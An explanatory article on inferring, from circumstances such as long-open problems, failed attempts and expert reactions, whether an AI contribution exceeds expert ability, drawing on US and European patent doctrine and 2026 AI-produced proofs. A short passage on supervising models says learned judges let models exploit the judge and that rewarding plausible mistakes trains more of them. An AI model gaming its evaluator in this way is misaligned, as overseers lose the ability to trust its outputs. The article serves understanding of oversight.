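# Indirect evidence that an AI contribution exceeds expert ability

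## What it means for a contribution to exceed expert ability

A contribution is a specific output offered as an advance, such as a proof, a design, a diagnosis, a drug candidate or a research idea. AI systems now produce contributions that specialists sometimes cannot assess by examining them. Anyone judging how good such a contribution is, and how hard it was to make, must reason from its circumstances: how long the problem stood open, who tried it and failed, whether someone else found the same answer, how specialists reacted, and what happened when people used the result. Patent courts have reasoned this way for more than a century, because lay judges must decide whether an invention went beyond ordinary skill.

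The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a recent case. In 1859, Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all non-trivial zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, lie on a single line in the complex plane. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a formal language in which a program verifies each step of an argument. Maier's *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (2026) reports that the code came with a four-page note but no paper. Dozens of people compiled the code within a day, and several independently written checkers accepted it. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) then declared "full confidence" that the proof is correct.

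These checks did not show why the hypothesis is true. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, said, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted in McBurnett, 2026, *After the heroes*). Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, listed three AI-assisted results in order of how "digested" they were: a human-readable proof about the Euler equations of fluid flow, a rougher but still readable one about the Navier-Stokes equations, and finally the Riemann proof.

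### Four claims

Someone who calls such a proof superhuman may mean that the contribution is correct (or, for a design or a drug, that it works), that it is new, that experts could not have produced it, or that experts cannot judge it. Any of these can be true while others are false. In the table, "judge" means to assess a contribution by examining it.

| Contribution | Correct? | New? | Beyond experts to produce? | Beyond experts to judge? |
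|---|---|---|---|---|
| The prime factors of a number too long for existing methods to factor | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| The sum of two random thousand-digit numbers | Yes | Almost certainly | No | No |
| A textbook theorem, proved again in a million lines of uncommented code | Yes | No | No | Yes, by reading alone |
| An unreadable text with no argument in it | No | Perhaps | No | Yes |

Factoring a large number is the standard example of a problem whose answer is hard to find and easy to check, because finding the factors may take longer than anyone is willing to wait, while checking them takes one multiplication. Research mathematics has less extreme cases. In August 2026 an unreleased version of Claude wrote a paper that made significant progress on an unresolved question about the Riemann zeta function, and Scientific American reported that mathematicians were impressed. Specialists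 could judge the value of the result even though they had not reached it themselves.

Unreadable text is the more misleading case, because readers can easily mistake obscurity for depth. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical papers by one of its models. Mihalis Dafermos, an expert at Princeton on the mathematics of black holes, told *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's weekly column on mathematics and AI, that he could not point to a specific flaw in several papers in his area because they were too vague to approach the standard of a proof. An expert's failure to find an error in such a paper is very little evidence in its favor. Other papers from the release were hard to read mostly because of their style. Chaim Goodman-Strauss of the Museum of Mathematics found novel ideas in a paper on a three-dimensional tile but called it "unnecessarily difficult to read".

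Size misleads in the same way. Alpöge at first said the written-out Riemann proof was more than 250,000 pages long, but later admitted that this figure was a joke (Landymore, 2026, *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). The real figure was about 60,000, and Alpöge was willing to bet that most of that was unnecessary.

Even the simplest of the claims, that a contribution is correct, needs to specify what is correct. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen on OpenAI's Navier-Stokes result of September 2026. They found that the Lean proof accompanying the result does not correspond to the written one, so the Lean proof can be correct while the correctness of the written proof remains open.

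The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that the Riemann code should not be called a proof, because a proof must be shareable and intelligible, and must give people insight. Their argument is about what mathematicians should want and reward. The hypothesis is still true if they are right, and their argument doesn't address whether mathematicians could have reached this result without Claude.

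### The comparison expert

Whether a contribution exceeds expert ability depends on which experts it is compared with. The comparison expert is the person or group whose ability the contribution supposedly exceeds, with a stated level of skill, amount of time and set of tools. Patent law uses a modest standard, a hypothetical competent practitioner called the "person of ordinary skill". Other possible standards are the best individual alive or a whole field working for decades. The choice can reverse the conclusion. For example, a diagnosis that most general practitioners would miss may take the right specialist a minute.

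Whether the Riemann proof exceeds expert ability depends on which experts it is compared with and what tools they have. The proof looks far beyond the reach of the whole field working without AI, since nobody found one in the 167 years after Riemann posed the problem, although this shows only that mathematicians did not produce a proof, not that they could not. It is within the ability of a strong number theorist who has Claude and several months, because that is how it was produced. Torres notes a contrast that Quanta's Konstantin Kakaes drew between Alpöge's months of repeated, expert-guided work and OpenAI's October results, most of which came from a single prompt. McBurnett quotes Alpöge as writing that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", but this remark compares the model with one mathematician over the last stretch of one project, not with number theory as a whole.

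Tools matter as much for judging a contribution as for producing one, so a comparison with experts also needs to specify a date. On the day of Alpöge's release, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Another mathematician, Brian Conrad, had been reading the draft for months. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several people had reported problems they had found with the help of AI models. The larger number of readers surely accounts for some of that speed, so the episode does not isolate the effect of the models. Still, it is no longer safe to claim, as it would have been a few years ago, that experts cannot check a 940-page argument in a day.

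### How experts fail to judge

Sometimes experts cannot establish whether a contribution is correct. The argument may be too vague, as Dafermos found, or a model's mistake may be hidden in a tedious calculation that no referee will redo. There may also be too much material to check. An algebraic topologist complained to Quanta Magazine that mathematicians lacked the resources to correct the record on OpenAI's papers. This last problem is a lack of resources more than of ability, but the effect is the same for someone waiting for a verdict.

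In other cases, experts can verify a contribution without knowing how difficult it was to produce. The Riemann proof is currently one of these cases. Tao reported that, on a very early analysis, it seemed to draw on the full power of modern work in arithmetic geometry and the Langlands program, a web of conjectures and theorems connecting number theory with other fields. That is compatible with either one startling new idea within a mass of known theory or an assembly of known theory so large that no human team had the stamina to carry it out.

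The same gap appears, even without a long proof, when the contribution is a new concept. Goedecke (2026), in *AI is breaking our proxies for expertise*, points out that outsiders readily recognise the solution of a hard problem as an achievement, while almost nobody can tell whether a new concept is difficult or insightful. He makes up an example, the "Goedecke set" of natural numbers whose digits add up to a prime. Anyone can confirm that the definition makes sense, but he says that finding out which concepts are worth having takes years or decades of work.

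Experts can judge other contributions, but only slowly, which doesn't help an overseer who must act before they finish. *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren't Impressed*, written by a mathematician for Scientific American, imagines a proof arriving by letter from a stranger. Its ideas might be brilliant or nonsensical, and telling which would take hours of reading line by line. Quanta estimated that judging OpenAI's October papers would take "months if not years". The delay depends partly on whether anyone is available to explain the work. When Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster released an earlier AI-assisted result on fluid equations in September, Buckmaster explained some of the key ideas to Tao over the phone (Tao, 2026). Mathematicians can also question the human author of the Riemann proof, but a paper generated from a single prompt has no such author.

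These failures call for different evidence. If the contribution may be incorrect, it helps to know that it worked when people used it. Successful use is only weak evidence when the sole doubt is about difficulty, and the history of earlier attempts is stronger evidence.

The psychology of expertise gives another reason for caution about experts' reactions to work at the edge of their field. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) reviews this research. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein concluded in 2009 that expert intuition is valid where the environment is regular enough to learn and the expert has practiced for a long time with feedback. James Shanteau had earlier stressed the need for verifiable standards and problems that can be divided into parts. Where these conditions are missing, as in long-range political forecasting, expert judgment tends to break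 down.

Goldfarb and colleagues also measured how well experts agreed when they applied written standards to AI answers about the news. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, the experts reached 0.83 and 0.69 on two measures of source quality, and 0.72 on neutrality. These are respectable figures, but the task was well within the experts' competence. A contribution that exceeds the whole field's ability is much harder to judge, since no one has practised on anything like it and feedback may take years. Agreement is likely to be lower there, and an expert's confident first reaction should carry less weight than the same expert's reaction to ordinary work.

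### Indirect evidence and the likelihood ratio

In mathematics and programming, developers can often score a model's output automatically by comparing answers or running tests. In other fields, according to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026), human supervision cannot keep pace with the volume and complexity of what models produce, and on tasks near or beyond expert difficulty, human evaluators may need a model's help to find errors. Developers can instead use a learned score or a second model's opinion, but such scores "remain proxies for the intended objective". Scores that rest less on independent evidence leave more room for errors that the model and judge share, and for models to learn to exploit the judge.

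If an overseer rewards an impressive-looking mistake, training will produce more of them. Dismissing sound work because nobody can follow it wastes the work, and supervisors also miss a warning that the system is more capable than they think. They then keep relying on human review as a safeguard after it has stopped working. Theorists of computation have proved how much a weak judge can establish about a stronger party's claims in idealised settings, but most contributions arise outside those settings. For these, the surrounding circumstances are often the best independent evidence available.

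An indicator is a fact about the circumstances of a contribution from which one infers its quality or difficulty. Its strength as evidence is its likelihood ratio: how much more probable the indicator is if the contribution exceeds expert ability than if it does not. Write *E* for the statement that the contribution exceeds the ability of a named comparison expert, and *I* for the indicator. Bayes' rule, in its odds form, is then

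$$\frac{P(E \mid I)}{P(\text{not } E \mid I)} = \frac{P(I \mid E)}{P(I \mid \text{not } E)} \times \frac{P(E)}{P(\text{not } E)}$$

The last fraction is the prior odds on *E*, before the indicator is known, the middle one is the likelihood ratio, and their product is the odds on *E* given the indicator. For example, prior odds of 1 to 99 and a likelihood ratio of 20 give odds of 20 to 99, a probability of about 17 percent.

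So a claim that starts out improbable enough can remain improbable even with a strong indicator in its favor. The same applies to correctness, where the prior odds are sometimes very low. Maier observes, for example, that claimed proofs of the Riemann hypothesis appear every year and almost all are wrong.

People forget the denominator of the likelihood ratio, which is the probability that experts would find a text baffling if it were not far beyond them. Experts would very likely be baffled by a text far beyond them, but they would also be baffled by a text that made no sense, and there are many more of those. Bafflement alone therefore has a likelihood ratio not far from 1 and should hardly change anyone's mind.

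An indicator also has a different ratio for each of the four claims. Alpöge's standing as a number theorist made it more likely, before any check, that his proof was correct, but it gave no reason to think that other number theorists could not have found the proof. The Lean checks raised the odds that the proof was correct about as far as any evidence could, but barely changed the odds that it was difficult.

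## How patent law judges inventions by their circumstances

A patent gives its owner the exclusive right to an invention for a limited time. To qualify in the United States, an invention must be new, useful and nonobvious. The test for nonobviousness compares the invention with the "prior art", which is everything already publicly known in the field. Section 103 of the Patent Act of 1952 bars a patent if the step from the prior art to the invention would have been obvious at the time to a person having ordinary skill in the field. The rule exists because people would make trivial improvements even without the promise of a patent, as Karshtedt (2021) explains in *Nonobviousness*, so exclusive rights over such improvements would burden the public without benefiting it.

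The person of ordinary skill is imaginary, like the "reasonable person" of negligence law, and knows all the prior art, including patents that nobody in the industry has looked up. The standard goes back to *Hotchkiss v. Greenwood* (1851), a Supreme Court case about doorknobs. The inventors had made a known design in clay or porcelain instead of metal or wood, and argued that the new knobs were cheaper and better. The Court rejected the patent as the work of "the skilful mechanic, not that of the inventor".

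*Hotchkiss* left open how large a step has to be. Congress did little to settle the question a century later, because it defined an obvious invention only as one that would have been obvious. In a 1950 opinion, Learned Hand, a federal appeals judge in New York, called the requirement "as fugitive, impalpable, wayward, and vague a phantom" as any in the law (quoted in Geers, 2010, *Common Sense and the Fact Finder Without Skill in the Art*).

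The judges who applied this standard were not engineers. Robbins (1964), in *Subtests of "Nonobviousness"*, wrote that an educated judge in the nineteenth century could usually understand an invention well enough to imagine being a craftsman in the field. Judges could no longer do this once inventions involved chemical formulas and electronic circuits. Each side in a lawsuit could hire experts, but Robbins thought them too partisan, and he doubted that anyone could teach a judge enough physics during a trial. He feared that judges would decide on a hunch.

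Courts had sometimes looked at another kind of evidence. In 1876 the Supreme Court upheld a patent on a method of setting artificial teeth in vulcanite, a hard rubber. Dentists already knew the properties of vulcanite and had long searched hard for a better material, but nobody had worked out how to use this one. The justices could see the force of this evidence without knowing much dentistry.

### Learned Hand and the refrigerator patents

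Hand's court, the Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, made this way of reasoning into a method. In *McCurrach v. Cheney Bros* (1945), the judges said they gave up their own "naive conclusions" about an invention when they could find "valid history to correct them". Hand (1946) gave the fullest statement of the method in *Safety Car Heating & Lighting Co. v. General Elec. Co*. He wrote that judges are laymen, likely "either to underrate, or to overrate" the difficulty of a discovery in a field they do not know. He did not think a general definition of invention would help them, because nearly every invention combines old parts and the achievement lies in choosing the combination. He thought they would do better to look at what happened before, during and after the invention appeared.

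Hand proposed four questions. How long had the field needed the invention before it appeared? How many people had tried to meet the need, and over what period? How many others arrived at the same invention at about the same time? And, "perhaps most important of all", how far did the invention replace what came before?

The case concerned household refrigerators. A refrigerator removes heat by evaporating a liquid. A compressor then helps turn the vapor back into liquid, which requires cooling. Manufacturers used water for this cooling until about 1920, when they began to use fans. Alan Livingston, who applied for his two patents in 1925, connected the fan's motor to the compressor's motor using an electrical arrangement engineers had known for over thirty years. His main aim was safety. He wanted the compressor to stop whenever the fan stopped, apparently because he feared pressure would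 otherwise build up and cause an explosion.

The patents' owner sued General Electric over a refrigerator whose compressor kept running whether or not the fan did. To cover that machine, the owner had to read the patents so broadly that the safety feature dropped out, and with it the best argument for their merit. Hand then went through the history:

- **Time without the invention:** Livingston applied only about five years after the industry took up air cooling, and his was not the first refrigerator with a fan.
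- **Earlier attempts:** Nobody had tried and failed to connect a compressor inside its sealed chamber with a fan outside.
- **Other solvers:** An inventor named Terry, working for Westinghouse, designed a magnetic coupling that Hand considered just as serviceable. In 1929, a month after Livingston's patents came out, Conrad of Westinghouse proposed the very arrangement that General Electric later used, and Hand saw no reason to think that he had borrowed it.
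- **Replacement of earlier methods:** No manufacturer adopted a compressor that depended on the fan. Half of General Electric's refrigerators had no fan at all, and Westinghouse gave up fans in 1941 although it had already paid for a license. General Electric did not start using the arrangement until 1937, when the patents had run more than half their term.

The owner pointed to the Westinghouse license as a sign of respect for the patents. Hand called it "the veriest featherweight", because Westinghouse had given $10,000 and some rights of its own for a package that included nine other patents. He concluded that Livingston had produced one of the countless variants that ordinary craftsmen turn out in any active field.

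Some of these facts are better evidence of difficulty than others. If nobody had tried and failed, the problem may have been easy, or nobody may have cared about it. Poor uptake shows that an invention was unimportant, but unimportant inventions can be very hard to make. Terry's and Conrad's work is better evidence because it shows what other engineers could do. But to count Terry's coupling against the patents, Hand had to make a technical judgment that it worked as well as Livingston's. His method let a judge understand less engineering, but the judge still needed to understand some.

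### From Hand's questions to a legal doctrine

Hand kept refining the questions. In a 1947 opinion that Geers quotes, he asked about the "density" of unsuccessful efforts around the time of the invention, presumably because people working then had much the same tools as the inventor. He reached the opposite result in the Second Circuit's *Reiner v. I. Leon Co* (1960), which concerned a metal clamp for holding curls in place. In the thirteen years before the inventors applied for their patent, others had devised seven clamps for the same purpose. One of the inventors had come from a war industry and had no experience with women's dress or adornment. Their clamp sold over a million units in its first year and 90 million in twelve years.

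Hand wrote in *Reiner* that judges who decided by themselves whether a new assembly of old parts was obvious would "substitute our ignorance" for the knowledge of people familiar with the subject. He again asked how long the need had existed and how many had tried to meet it, and he also asked how long the means had been available in neighboring fields. This last question helps distinguish a hard problem from one that became easy when a missing tool arrived. The patent's owners won, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the other side's appeal (*I. Leon Co. v. Reiner*, 1961).

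Robbins, then a law student, tried to turn such questions into a system. He proposed six "subtests", including long-felt demand, commercial success, simultaneous solution and professional approval. For each, he asked what facts a court would need, how much they would prove, whether a judge could handle them and how they bore on obviousness. Some later writers count seven subtests because they separate the failure of others from long-felt demand.

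Robbins's fifth subtest, commercial acquiescence, relies on competitors' behavior. A company that pays for a license when it could copy the product for free probably believes the patent is valid. So does a company that spends heavily to reach the same result another way, which Robbins called "circuminvention". But a license may be cheaper than a lawsuit, and a few large companies may accept one another's doubtful patents to keep outsiders out of the market.

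Robbins had a low opinion of the remaining subtest, an application's progress through the Patent Office. Some courts had held it against inventors that an examiner made them narrow their claims. He objected that an inventor may narrow a claim simply to make it clearer, and that penalizing this would reward applicants for hiring cautious lawyers. He also saw that a patent owner could fake some of the evidence. A company that dominated its industry could hold back a solution to make the problem look hard, whereas a company in a competitive industry would fear that a rival might solve it first.

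Two years later the Supreme Court cited his note in *Graham v. John Deere Co. of Kansas City* (1966), still the leading case on nonobviousness. The Court told judges to establish what the prior art contained, how the invention differed from it, and what level of skill was ordinary in the field. They could then use "secondary considerations" such as commercial success, long-felt need and the failure of others to help them understand the invention's origin. The Court allowed this evidence because judges could handle it more easily than technical facts and because it might protect them from hindsight.

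In one of the companion cases, such evidence did not save a patent on an insecticide spray pump with a cap that stopped leaks during shipping. The owner, Cook Chemical, showed that the industry had long wanted such a device, that a rival named Calmar had tried and failed to make one, and that the product sold widely. Two lower courts found this persuasive. But the Supreme Court observed that, to get the patent, Cook Chemical had narrowed its claims to a particular seal and a small gap under the cap. A 1953 patent on pouring spouts already showed both. Failures from before 1953 therefore proved nothing, and it made no difference that nobody in the industry seemed to have looked up the older patent. The need and the failures concerned leakproof sprayers in general, not the small step that Cook Chemical had patented.

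On the same day, the Court upheld a patent on a water-activated battery, partly because experts had disbelieved the inventor. Karshtedt points out that the justices made almost no use of their new framework in that case. They never said whether experts' disbelief was a secondary consideration.

*Graham* only permitted courts to look at such evidence. The Federal Circuit, which Congress created in 1982 to hear nearly all patent appeals, made it compulsory. Markey (1983) wrote in *Stratoflex, Inc. v. Aeroquip Corporation* that judges must always take secondary considerations into account when they are present, and that these may be the "most probative and cogent evidence in the record". The court still held the patent invalid. A year later, in *Simmons Fastener Corporation v. Illinois Tool Works, Inc* (1984), the court found that a trial court had erred by leaving such evidence out. Supporters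 of the doctrine, such as the law firm Finnegan, sometimes add that "secondary" means later in time, not less important.

The Federal Circuit had another defense against hindsight, the "teaching, suggestion or motivation" test. Under this test, a combination of known parts was obvious only if something in the prior art, the problem or the skilled person's knowledge would have led that person to combine them. In *KSR v. Teleflex* (2007), a dispute over car pedals, the Supreme Court rejected the Federal Circuit's rigid use of the test and told judges to allow for the skilled person's common sense. A judge has to supply that common sense, which brings back some of the intuition that Hand distrusted. Darrow (2011) writes in *Secondary Considerations* that the Court gave secondary considerations a single sentence. He believes the decision still made them more important, because judges with a looser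 test need more evidence of other kinds, and he finds that lower courts did begin to give them more weight.

### The indicators and the inference behind each

There is no official list of secondary considerations. The courts and textbooks that Darrow surveyed counted anything from seven to "a couple of dozen". The table combines his lists with those of Robbins and Karshtedt. For each indicator, the last column gives another possible explanation, which would weaken the inference. All the indicators count in an invention's favor except the last two, which count against it.

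| Indicator | Inference | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Long-felt need | People would have met the need sooner if the solution had been obvious | The necessary tools arrived only recently |
| Failure of others | Skilled people looked for the solution and missed it | They did not know the prior art |
| Time since the relevant prior art appeared | The parts lay ready for years and nobody combined them | Nobody had a reason to |
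| Skilled people moving in another direction | Specialists thought other routes more promising | The other routes were cheaper |
| Prior art that "teaches away" | Published work discouraged the route that succeeded | The warning concerned a different use |
| Skepticism of experts | Specialists doubted that it could work | They misunderstood the proposal |
| Unexpected results | A skilled person would not have predicted the performance | An obvious step happened to have a surprising benefit |
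| The inventor's effort and expense | Obvious solutions seldom need long research | The research was inefficient |
| Commercial success | Rivals would have taken the profit earlier if they had seen how | Advertising, price or market power |
| Licensing and acquiescence | Competitors pay because they think the patent valid | A license costs less than a lawsuit |
| Copying | Competitors could not easily devise their own solution | Copying is cheap, or they think the patent invalid |
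| Professional approval | Experts who know the field regard it as an advance | They admire its usefulness, not its difficulty |
| Utility | Others had good reason to make something so useful | Useful things can be easy to make |
| Patents in other countries | Other examiners also found it inventive | They missed the same prior art |
| The accused infringer's conduct | The rival tried to buy the patent or admitted that it was nonobvious | The rival wanted to avoid a dispute |
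| Progress through the patent office | Rejections and narrowed claims suggest a small step | The applicant was only clarifying the claims |
| Simultaneous solution | Several people reached it at once, so it was probably obvious | The other solvers were exceptional experts |

Karshtedt would sort this evidence by date. Some of it, such as failed attempts or published warnings, arises independently of the invention, usually before the patent application. These facts bear directly on what a skilled person faced at the time. Sales, praise and copying come afterwards, in response to the invention, and it takes more inferences to get from them to how difficult the invention was. A patent owner who relies on later evidence has more to prove, though Karshtedt does not claim that such evidence is always weaker. The distinction is more useful than *Graham*'s division into primary and secondary evidence,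 which does not depend on when a fact arose.

The same indicator can also be stronger evidence in one industry than in another. Geers argues that commercial success, copying and praise deserve the most weight for traditional mechanical inventions, the least for computer inventions, and something in between for drugs.

### Nexus

An indicator counts only if it has a "nexus", which the law firm Finnegan (2014) describes as a link between the evidence and the merits of the claimed invention. Without this requirement, a company could defend a trivial patent by pointing to sales that came from good advertising. Darrow cites a 1991 case in which a court attributed a product's success to aggressive advertising, including safety claims that the US Food and Drug Administration later found to be unfounded.

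The burden of proof starts with the patent's owner, who offers evidence that the successful product is the invention described in the patent. It then shifts to the challenger, who can show that something else caused the success. In some cases courts presume that the invention caused the success, so the owner doesn't have to separate the invention's effect from that of everything else about the product.

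The Federal Circuit limited this presumption in *Fox Factory v. SRAM* (2019). SRAM owned a patent on a bicycle chainring, the toothed wheel that the pedals turn, with alternating narrow and wide teeth that help keep the chain on. To defend the patent, SRAM relied on the sales and praise of its X-Sync chainrings. The Patent Office's appeal board presumed a nexus, and the Federal Circuit held that this was a mistake. The presumption applies only when a product embodies the claimed features and is "coextensive" with them, meaning that anything else in the product is insignificant. The X-Sync rings also had teeth shaped to fill most of the space in the chain, a feature that this patent did not claim and that SRAM had credited with holding the chain in place. An owner who loses the presumption can still prove the link by showing that the success or praise resulted from what was distinctive about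 the claimed invention.

Karshtedt wants to extend nexus to time, so that a patent owner would also have to connect later events to the state of the field on the filing date. Both links matter for AI contributions. Journalists may cover a result because a famous company announced it, and experts who call it easy a year later may have better tools than they had when it appeared.

### The European Patent Office

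The European equivalent of nonobviousness is "inventive step". Examiners at the European Patent Office usually pick the closest prior art, work out what technical problem the invention solves compared with it, and ask whether a skilled person would have arrived at the solution, not merely whether they could have.

The Office's guidelines recognize secondary indicators, including long-felt need and unexpected technical effects, but give them less weight. Commercial success alone does not count, but immediate success can count alongside evidence of a long-felt need if it comes from the invention's technical features rather than from selling techniques or advertising. The Office's Boards of Appeal have held that looking for such indicators cannot replace a technically skilled assessment of the invention against the prior art. They use the indicators mainly when that assessment leaves them in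 doubt.

This more reserved approach is what one would expect from Hand's argument. He advised lay judges to consider an invention's circumstances, whereas the European boards include members with technical qualifications, who can better assess the invention directly and so have less to gain from its history.

### How reliable the indicators are

Studies have shown that intuition is not a reliable way to judge whether an invention was obvious. In experiments published in 2006, the law professor Gregory Mandel gave mock jurors written scenarios based on real patent disputes. Some participants read only about the problem and the prior art, while others also read the inventor's solution. All of them then judged whether a solution would have been obvious beforehand to a person of ordinary skill. In a scenario about teaching baseball pitchers how to grip the ball, about a quarter of those who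 had not seen the solution thought one would have been obvious, compared with about three quarters of those who had. Telling participants to avoid hindsight did little to reduce the difference. Geers reports that, after further experiments, Mandel argued that no doctrine in patent law was enough to overcome hindsight bias.

These participants were not engineers, and those who had not seen the solution may have called it nonobvious because they could not think of it themselves, even if any craftsman would have seen it at once. The experiment shows how strongly knowing the answer changes people's judgment, but not which group judged more accurately.

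Historical evidence avoids part of this problem, because the number of people who failed before an invention does not change once the solution is known. Hindsight can still affect how much weight a judge gives this evidence, since a judge who already finds the solution obvious can dismiss those people as careless. The Supreme Court may have made a related mistake in *Graham* itself when it said that a skilled person "would immediately see" how to improve the plow clamp in the main case, without pointing to evidence that anyone had recognized the problem. Karshtedt cites two critics, Glynn Lunney and Christian Johnson, who consider this an example of the hindsight the Court had warned against.

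Courts use the indicators less often than the *Stratoflex* rule might suggest. Mandel examined 93 court opinions on obviousness from an eighteen-month period in 2004 and 2005, and Darrow reports that only 41 of them included any evidence of secondary considerations. Commercial success was the most common kind, appearing in 33 percent of all the decisions and in 76 percent of those that considered any such evidence. Long-felt need came second. Some of the gap is due to the parties, because judges can only weigh what the lawyers present. But judges also vary widely in how much they discuss the evidence. One trial court discussed eight secondary considerations under separate headings, while another gave the whole subject one sentence in an opinion of more than 16,000 words. Thomas (2011), in *Secondary Considerations in Nonobviousness Analysis*, examined how courts have used this evidence since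 *KSR*.

Favorable evidence often fails to change the result. Darrow mentions a paving machine that the Supreme Court found obvious in 1969 despite evidence of licensing, commercial success, foreign patents, praise, copying, skepticism and long-felt need. In *Merck Sharp & Dohme Corp. v. Hospira, Inc.*, which the Federal Circuit decided in 2017, the trial judge had found that Hospira tried five other formulations before it resorted to a process covered by Merck's patent. The judge accepted this as a sign of nonobviousness but considered the prior art stronger evidence that the process was obvious, and Merck's appeal failed.

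The clearest example of disagreement is Apple's lawsuit against Samsung over the iPhone's "slide to unlock" feature, which Karshtedt describes. Samsung had found an older phone that unlocked when a user swept a finger across the screen, and a wall-mounted air conditioning control with a sliding switch on its touchscreen. Apple replied that its feature had solved the old problem of accidental calls from a pocket, that Samsung had copied it, and that it had helped to sell the iPhone. A jury sided with Apple. Three Federal Circuit judges overturned the verdict and called Apple's secondary evidence weak. The full court restored the verdict in 2016 and called the same evidence "particularly strong". Neither group had a rule for how much weight to give the evidence.

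Critics of the doctrine disagree about what is wrong with it. Some doubt the evidence. Robert Merges, for example, argued in 1988 that commercial success is often a poor sign of a significant technical advance. Karshtedt blames *Graham*'s two categories, which have led some courts to treat secondary considerations only as rebuttal and others to treat them as part of the main case.

Defenders reply that the alternatives are worse. Geers argues that decision makers with no training in a field need evidence from the people who work in it. Darrow blames the inconsistency on the lack of an agreed framework and would write fourteen factors into the statute as a checklist. He cites a study in which surgical complications fell by more than a third after hospitals introduced a checklist. The comparison is weaker than it looks because judges, unlike surgeons who see their patients' complications, never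 find out which inventions were really obvious.

This also limits what anyone can learn from studies of court decisions, because a ruling does not independently measure how hard the invention was to make. If patents with strong secondary evidence survive more often, the evidence may have tracked real difficulty, or it may only have persuaded the judges. The cases are also an unusual sample, since most patents never reach a courtroom and lawyers present the indicators that help their side. Such studies measure how often courts use the indicators and how much influence they have. To measure the indicators' accuracy, researchers would need to give the original problems to skilled people who had never seen the solutions, limit them to the tools of the time, and count how many succeeded.

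### What does not carry over to AI

The standard for a patent is lower than the standard for most claims about superhuman AI. An invention can be nonobvious to an ordinary practitioner even if dozens of leading experts could have made it. Robbins accepted this when he wrote that a second solution by an expert need not defeat a patent. An indicator that is good evidence of more than ordinary skill may therefore have a likelihood ratio close to 1 for the claim that a contribution exceeds the best experts' ability.

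The legal standard is in one respect stricter than a comparison with real experts, because it assumes that the person of ordinary skill knows every earlier patent and publication. That assumption counted against Cook Chemical. An AI model that combines two obscure papers might produce something that is legally obvious but that no living specialist would have found. Whether that exceeds expert ability depends on whether the model is compared with a real expert, who has read only some of the literature, or an imaginary one who has read all of it.

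Patent judges also seldom have to rely on circumstances alone. They have technical witnesses, however partisan, and under *Graham* they compare the invention with the prior art and look at its history. Someone assessing a 17-million-line proof may have no expert who can make that comparison. They would then have to rely almost entirely on the indicators, which courts have rarely done.

Section 103 also provides that the way someone made an invention does not count against it. According to the official note to the section, long toil and a flash of genius are equally acceptable. But the method matters a great deal when judging an AI system's ability. A design that a model produced from one prompt is different evidence from the best of a million attempts that engineers filtered by testing, even if the two designs are identical.

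Finally, obviousness is a separate question from correctness. The parties to a patent dispute usually agree that the invention works, and often the defendant is being sued for selling it. Courts have therefore had little practice using circumstances to tell a brilliant contribution from a false one. The failure of earlier researchers may show that a problem is hard, but it does not show that the latest answer is right.

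## Long-open problems and the failures of others

If many capable people look for a solution and don't find it, the solution was probably hard to find. Patent law treats long-felt need and the failure of others as separate kinds of evidence for this, but Robbins treated them together in *Subtests of "Nonobviousness"* because they rest on the same reasoning. Product defects cost money, which gives businesses a reason to fix them, so a defect that persists for years probably has no obvious fix.

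Robbins called earlier failures "a simulated laboratory test" of whether a solution is obvious to skilled people. The result of such a test depends on who took part and under what conditions.

### When a failure counts

A search proves little if the searchers did not know what their field had published. In 1928 a federal court discounted the many experiments of Irving Langmuir, a renowned physicist, because he had been "traveling, all unknown to him, over a field already well explored".

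The searchers must also have made a real effort. Robbins suggested measuring effort in hours or money and comparing it with what similar problems in the field had required. He gave no credit for mindless repetition, since it can take far more hours than a well-equipped technician's work and achieve less. In 1961, a court found it persuasive that government scientists had failed to solve a problem during a national emergency, when they presumably had the ability and the motivation.

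The knowledge and tools available must also have been the same for the failed attempts as for the successful one. For example, failures from before the 1953 pouring-spout patent did not help Cook Chemical.

Robbins's last condition was that the delay should be longer than the field normally takes to solve its problems, which in medicine is a long time. *The Struggling Hypothetical* (Ni, 2026), an article on patents and AI drug discovery, cites industry figures that a new medicine takes ten to fifteen years to develop on average and that only 12 percent of candidates entering clinical trials win US approval. It is therefore ordinary for a disease to go ten years without a drug while several candidates fail, though the same record would be remarkable for a bicycle part.

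Nobody can have a long-felt need for an invention that opens a wholly new field, and Robbins did not think a quick solution should count against an inventor.

*In Cyclobenzaprine, an Objective Failure to Reach a Long-Felt Need*, a note on a Federal Circuit case about a muscle relaxant, complains that courts "spin mountains from evidentiary molehills" when they look for long-felt need. It also criticizes them for treating the same disputable details as evidence for several different indicators. For example, if three laboratories tried and failed to make a drug, their failure suggests both that people wanted the drug and that it was hard to make, but a judge who treats these as two independent pieces of evidence counts the same failure twice.

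### How much a failed year of work should count

A simple model shows how much a record of failure should change an estimate of difficulty. Let $\lambda$ be the average number of solutions that experts would find per expert-year (one expert working full time for a year), and suppose this rate is constant. Since $\lambda$ is unknown in advance, suppose it has an exponential prior with mean 0.1, which allows for some very easy problems and some very hard ones.

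The prior density is proportional to $e^{-10\lambda}$, and the chance that $T$ expert-years all fail is $e^{-\lambda T}$. Multiplying them gives $e^{-(10+T)\lambda}$, so after the failures $\lambda$ still has an exponential distribution, but its mean has fallen to $1/(10+T)$. Averaging over that distribution gives the chance that the next $s$ expert-years will produce a solution:

$$P(\text{success in the next } s \mid T \text{ failed}) = \frac{s}{10+T+s}$$

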